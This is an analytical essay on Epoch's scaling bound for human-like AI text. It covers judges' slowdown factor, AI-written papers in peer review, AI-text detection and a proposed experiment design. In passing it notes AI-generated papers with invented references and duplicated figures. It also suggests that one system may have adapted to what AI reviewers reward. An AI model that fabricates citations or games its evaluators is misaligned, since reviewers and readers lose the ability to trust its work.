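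The quality of the judge is a more serious difficulty. Sempere, in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but doubted the slowdown factor, because a judge who knew about their own slowdown could correct for it and update faster. Sempere guessed that people have an error rate, and sometimes update in the opposite direction from an ideal reasoner. The judges who picked GPT-4.5 over real people in 73% of games made this error. A reviewer who takes fluent prose as a sign of sound reasoning would make the same kind of mistake, and reading more fluent prose would not correct it.

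Sempere also worried about models whose output is nearly always human-like but occasionally contains an obvious giveaway. This is more likely in manuscripts than in chats, because a single invented reference among thousands of ordinary tokens can reveal that a model wrote the text. The average divergence per token describes such a text poorly.

One objection from readers of Barnett's post was that important scientific papers go beyond all previous papers, so a model that matched the distribution of existing ones might only rehash what is known. Barnett answered that he aimed to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that GPT-3.5 could already write new poems. This is a reasonable hope, but it substitutes reliable thinking for the quantity in the formula, which is only how closely a model matches existing text.

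Another reader doubted that a paper's length was the right horizon. The equations of physics are short, but finding them requires keeping a lot in mind. If the horizon should cover the months of work behind a paper, 5,600 tokens is far too low.

A third reader pointed out that most science requires observing the world. Barnett agreed and said it was questionable to assume that transformative AI would soon follow good AI reasoners. On this view, the method bounds the compute needed for reasoning, and a further argument is needed to bound the compute for transformative AI.

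Text alone also can't show whether anyone ran the experiment a paper describes. Barnett answered that papers that are good and not fraudulent must come from a process that does real research. A judge has to look beyond the text to check this. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, but a judge who can rerun the code is much harder to fool than one who only reads. With such a judge, s would be lower and the bound higher.

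### AI-written papers in peer review

Peer reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is good enough, not who wrote it, but their decisions are the most direct evidence on whether AI systems can do the task Epoch chose.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, a system that picks an idea, runs experiments and writes the manuscript. With the organizers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers accepted one, and the team then withdrew all three. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions. If each paper had a 70% chance, at most one would be accepted 22% of the time, so the result is consistent with papers that were anywhere from ordinary to poor by the workshop's standards. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific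 community isn’t ready* reports that Clune considered the papers "okay but not great". They contained invented references and duplicated figures. Each paper took about 15 hours and $140 to produce.

The AI Scientist runs on existing models such as GPT-4o, whose estimated training compute is about a billionth of Liu's figure for a model that writes human-like papers. Nobody concluded from the system's workshop acceptance that general intelligence had arrived, so getting a paper into a workshop is a much easier test than being indistinguishable from a scientist.

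Experts have been harsher on more open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and about $3,000 of model use to research two topics from unpublished conference papers. According to a Chinese news report (科技小蘑菇, 2026, *智能的边界*), expert reviewers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to strange experimental designs and to sweeping conclusions from a few failed tests. The agents had used less than half their budget. The reviews support the premise in one respect, since the experts found the lack of competence by reading the papers.

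Results are better on narrower topics. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten medical AI researchers rated 20 manuscripts on detecting an eye disease from images, without knowing which ones an AI system had written. The system's papers scored about as well as papers from three established conferences. Another of its papers got into a conference that accepted 36.8% of its 114 submissions.

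The most impressive figures come from automated reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system beat the best human results on 86 of 107 research problems. Two AI reviewers rated the system's papers above the average for papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. An audit reran the code and found no invented references among 1,814, a great improvement on the AI Scientist. But the system revises its papers through simulated peer review, so it may have adapted to what AI reviewers reward.

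AI reviewers don't seem to favor AI writing in general. On the open-access platform described in *AiraXiv* (2026), they gave AI-generated submissions lower average scores than human-written ones. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a gap of one point out of five in another large set of reviews. But AI reviewers' scores are only a moderate guide to human judgment, and on AiraXiv their correlation with human decisions was 0.43. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), reviews that also examined the work behind the papers exposed three kinds of failure, and the paper likewise concludes that an automated reviewer's scores can't be trusted on their own.

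Whether anyone can tell that an AI wrote a text is a separate question. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* reviews a study in which eight experienced reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling AI-written research abstracts from human ones. Detection was more successful with software and a full manuscript. NeurIPS (2026) required submissions to its position paper track to be substantially human-written, and the track's chairs used the detector Pangram to check. In their tests, Pangram flagged every section of ten papers that ChatGPT had written. It did not flag half or more of the text in any of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, which were written before ChatGPT existed.

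The chairs then rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review and requested evidence of the authors' own work for another 123. They based these decisions on how the papers were written, not on the quality of the arguments. Barnett and Besiroglu's definition of indistinguishability lets the judge use tools, so by that definition the models' default writing is still distinguishable from human writing at manuscript length. This may not hold for an author who uses imitation prompts or fine-tuning, which make detection harder.

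### Competence without imitation

Mathematics now provides a stronger example than Barnett and Besiroglu's Go program of an AI that is competent without being indistinguishable from a human. In a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes how a system from the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known open problem about the limits of quantum speedups. The system had a complete proof on the third day, which was verified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. It then improved the result twice.

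Lean checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of whether it reads like a mathematician's. Software still recognizes the default prose of 2026 models almost every time. In at least part of mathematics, models have therefore reached expert ability before they can imitate experts, which is possible because the compute estimate is an upper bound.

It also suggests that the bound is very loose. Even the high estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes only 100,000 chips. Reaching 2 × 10^31 FLOP in the same time would take about 4 billion such chips, or about 60 million if algorithms had become 64 times as efficient since 2023. No developer has trained a model at close to that scale. The formula doesn't count the additional compute the system used while running to produce the proof, and proving a theorem is only part of a scientist's work. Even so, Epoch's allowance of a few orders of magnitude looks too small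 for mathematics, although the systems involved are still built on deep learning.

A comment on Barnett's post anticipated this, arguing that code and mathematics would advance faster than other fields because developers can easily let a model act and see the consequences. A model that learns from whether its proofs pass verification doesn't need to copy how people write them. Laboratory experiments provide similar feedback, but they can take weeks and cost a lot, so learning from feedback instead of imitation may be much less effective there.

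## How to run a test that would measure the missing quantity

Estimates of the slowdown factor s range from about 6 to several hundred. Much of that spread comes from guesses about how many tokens the judges read and how much evidence each token carried. In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that would measure s directly, but nobody appears to have run it.

### The proposed experiment

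A volunteer reads a text by either a person or a model, pressing a key to reveal each new word. The volunteer stops when 90% confident and labels the text "artificial" or "human-written". Barnett and Besiroglu want volunteers with a lot of practice at the task. Dividing the average number of words they need by the number an ideal discriminator would need gives s. Repeating this with several models would also test whether s is constant.

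Volunteers earn rewards for both speed and calibration, which here means being right about 90% of the time. Rewarding only speed would lead them to guess after a few words, and rewarding only accuracy would lead them to read to the end.

Even so, people who say they are 90% sure may be right more or less often than that, so the experimenter should use their actual accuracy. If they are right with probability p, the reasoning that gave 1.76 nats for the ideal discriminator says that they used, on average,

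(2p − 1) × ln(p / (1 − p)) nats.

That is 0.83 nats at 80% accuracy, 1.76 at 90% and 4.5 at 99%. The volunteers' accuracy would also show whether they miss evidence or underweight it, because volunteers who underweight it would almost never be wrong.

### Human writing has no known probabilities

The comparison needs an ideal discriminator, and Liu doubts that anyone can calculate one for human text. In Liu's account of the proposal, a perfect imitator of humans copies random passages from a large collection of human writing. A phrase such as "technically fork" is possible in English but may never occur in the collection, so its probability under the human distribution is unclear. Statistical smoothing methods assign some probability to unseen phrases, but Liu notes that this gets complicated.

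Barnett and Besiroglu need only the average divergence D, not the probability of every phrase, but D depends on the entropy of human text, which is also unknown.

Liu proposes having people tell apart two language models, or one model at two temperatures, so that software can calculate the exact probability of any text under both. Liu would run this as a betting game, in which the player pays a few cents of play money for each new character and then divides the whole bankroll between the two models. Liu expects that, at the right price per character, players will stop buying characters at odds of about 10 to 1. The scoring would need care, since a player who wants the highest average winnings should bet everything on the more likely model, even at 60% confidence.

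The drawback is that people have read human writing all their lives and aren't as familiar with any particular model's writing. Their slowdown might therefore be larger when telling two models apart than when telling a model from a person, at least until they had practiced a lot.

A third design keeps the human text but compares several models, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the entropy. On human passages, the evidence per token is L − E, where L is the model's measurable loss on those passages and E is the entropy. A judge with slowdown s uses evidence at a rate of (L − E)/s per token. Between two models, E cancels, so the difference in the judge's rate is the difference in loss divided by s.

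Suppose that judges who are right 90% of the time need 200 tokens of human text to rule out a small model with a loss of 2.4 nats, and 400 tokens to rule out a larger one with a loss of 2.1. They used 0.0088 and 0.0044 nats per token. Dividing the difference in loss, 0.3, by the difference in rates, 0.0044, gives an s of about 68, so E is 1.8. Two models will always give values for s and E, so a third is needed to test whether s is constant.

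### The nearest existing experiments

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) also used gradually revealed text, in an online game where players see a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The first sentence is always human-written, and at some point the passage usually switches to text generated by a language model. Players stop at the sentence where they think the switch happened. They get five points for the exact sentence, one point less for each sentence they are late, and nothing for stopping too early.

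The players were students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. They produced 42,165 judgments, of which the researchers kept 21,646. The passages were news, stories, recipes and presidential speeches. The models were versions of GPT-2 and a similar model called CTRL, all with at most 1.6 billion parameters. Players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When a model took over, 72.3% of players' choices fell on a sentence the model had written.

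Players scored better against the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 than against the 1.5-billion-parameter version, as the Direct Approach predicts. In a second round, players' scores against the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not differ significantly from scores against the larger GPT-2. Dugan and colleagues suspect that distinguishing the best models with the sentence-by-sentence format would take orders of magnitude more data.

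Fine-tuning the larger GPT-2 on recipes cut its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 8.98 to 4.78. The loss fell by 0.63 nats per token, several times D for GPT-4, yet players found the fine-tuned model's recipes no harder to detect, and perhaps slightly easier. This is weaker evidence against the Direct Approach than it looks, because the loss describes the model's full distribution and the players never saw text sampled from it. The software drew each token only from the likeliest candidates, which together made up 40% of the probability.

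This truncation also rules out calculating s from the main results. Human writers often choose a token outside the permitted set, and a single such token would be enough for an ideal discriminator to identify the writer as human. It would therefore need only a few tokens, whatever the model's loss. The game can measure how many sentences of machine text people read before they notice the change, and the released data would allow a count in tokens. But noticing a change within a passage differs from judging a whole text, because the human opening gives players something to compare with.

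An older study, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to the proposed design. Participants read the first 16 tokens of a text and judged whether a person or a machine had written it, then judged again each time the length was doubled, up to 192 tokens. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 generated the machine texts. Accuracy rose with length. University students who had gone through ten examples together reached 71.4% at 192 tokens, and the best of them reached 85% or more. Paid online workers without that preparation stayed around 50%.

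We can roughly estimate s because part of the machine text came from the model's full distribution. Under the original Chinchilla law, the penalty for this model's size alone is 0.39 nats per token, or 74 nats over 192 tokens. The students were right about this text 71% of the time, which corresponds to 0.6 nats, so s was at least about 120. A classifier that the researchers trained on hundreds of thousands of examples was right 79% of the time, which corresponds to only 1.3 nats. Either the law greatly overstates the evidence in these texts or the classifier missed nearly all of it. A trained classifier is therefore a doubtful substitute for the exact probabilities.

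### Models and texts

The scaling law describes base models, so the main experiment should use base models and draw tokens from their full distribution. Also testing the assistant built on each one would show how much post-training changes s. The experimenter needs access to the models' probabilities, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

All the models should come from one family, with the same training data and tokenizer, so that compute is the main difference between them. They must also cover a wide range of compute, because the predicted length grows only about fourfold when compute grows 10,000-fold.

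The texts should range from about 50 tokens, typical of a five-minute chat with a persona, to 5,000, close to the length of a scientific manuscript. For a model on GPT-4's scale and an s of 53, the formula predicts that judges will be 60% accurate at 50 tokens and over 99% accurate at 5,000. If judges stop improving at 500 tokens, s is growing with length, and a value measured on short texts can't support a bound for manuscripts. Revealing 5,000 tokens word by word would be tedious, so the longer texts could appear a sentence or paragraph at a time. A 5,000-token text would still take about 15 minutes to read.

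Since the bound concerns expert work, at least some of the texts should be scientific papers, with the person and the model both starting from the same title and abstract. Suitable human papers are hard to find because those from before ChatGPT are probably in the models' training data, and a chatbot may have helped write the newer ones. Researchers who train their own model family can keep a set of old papers out of the training data, which is another reason to use such a family.

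### Judges, feedback and payment

Testing the bound requires judges who know both the subject and the habits of AI writing, and none of the detection studies described earlier had such a group. Having lay readers judge the same texts would show how much that knowledge matters.

Judges should get feedback while they practice, and measurement should begin when they stop improving. In the "Real or Fake Text?" game, one group of students received course credit for 30 minutes of play, whatever their score, and did not improve. The other group received a guide to spotting generated text and credit that depended on their points, and did improve. The experiment can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the incentive, though of the exit survey answers, having read the guide was the best predictor of a high score in the game.

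Payment rules also need testing before the experiment starts. Dugan and colleagues had to remove answers from students who had noticed that they could earn points without effort by always choosing the last sentence.

### How many verdicts are enough

Suppose judges are really right 55% of the time, and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that this is better than guessing, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent verdicts they need is

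n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 783.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of success. With 783 verdicts, at least 419 correct would be significant, and judges with 55% accuracy would average 431 correct.

Verdicts from one person aren't independent, because some people are better judges than others. If skill varies as much as it did in Lancaster University's quiz on hotel reviews, and each judge gives 20 verdicts, the test needs more verdicts in total, about 1,300 from 66 judges. Passages also vary in difficulty, so each should go to only a few judges.

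Showing that people beat chance still leaves s very uncertain. For a two-party test with 783 independent verdicts, the table gives the 95% range for the evidence used and the resulting uncertainty in the compute bound, which varies as the 6.5th power of s.

| Observed accuracy | 95% range | Evidence used (nats) | Uncertainty in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51.5–58.5% | 0.003–0.09 | Nearly 10 orders of magnitude |
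| 75% | 72–78% | 0.68–1.20 | 40 times |
| 90% | 88–92% | 2.7–4.0 | 12 times |

A study in which judges perform near chance therefore can't measure s at any practical size. This is the best argument for letting judges stop when they are ready, because each judge then gets close to 90% accuracy with every model, as long as the texts are long enough.

The other large unknown is the required length of text. To narrow it down, Barnett and Besiroglu suggest trying the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and comparing its bounds with the compute that programs needed to master those games.

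### Harder conversations

A chat test can also be harder because the judge knows more. In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats for up to ten minutes with two people, a friend and someone pretending to be that friend. In a first study with only human players, judges picked the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds.

The researchers then built a system to impersonate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, with an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. The judges were friends who had known the author for six years on average, and nobody had told them that an AI was playing. They chose the system over another friend's impersonation in 7 of 10 rounds. When the author played against the system, the judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

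Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as suggestive. With 20 rounds, a significant result requires at least 15 correct choices, and judges with a true accuracy of 65% would reach that only about one time in four. With about 85 rounds, they would get a significant result 80% of the time.

Friends are useful judges for the Direct Approach because they have read years of one person's messages, which makes them closer to an ideal discriminator than strangers are. Several noticed that the system exaggerated the author's habits, using too many emojis and a favorite phrase at the wrong point in the conversation. But the rules discouraged personal questions, which would have been the easiest way to identify the system.

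Chat researchers could also track accuracy over time by asking judges for a probability after every reply, as Ippolito and colleagues did with verdicts on passages. This would give a curve for each judge and avoid comparing separate groups at five and 15 minutes. Judges in the Finnish test gave a verdict in every round, but 36 games are too few to trace a curve. Asking repeatedly might also make judges stick to their first guess.

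The longest test with agreed rules will settle a bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), they staked $20,000 for charity on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029, with Kapor betting against it. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

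At the pace of the 15-minute games, a judge would read 600 to 1,200 tokens from the computer. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and a slowdown factor s of 53, the formula gives a 5% to 12% chance of fooling two of the three judges. If s is 10, the chance is below 1%. A pass would be much stronger evidence against a small slowdown factor than the five-minute results are, although a model could also pass because judges misread the clues. A failure would be weaker evidence, because even a perfect imitator would miss the ranking requirement in almost half of all trials.

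The Turing test bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor is still open, and no qualifying session appears to have taken place. According to the prediction-market page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can decide it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on Metaculus, where forecasters have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%.
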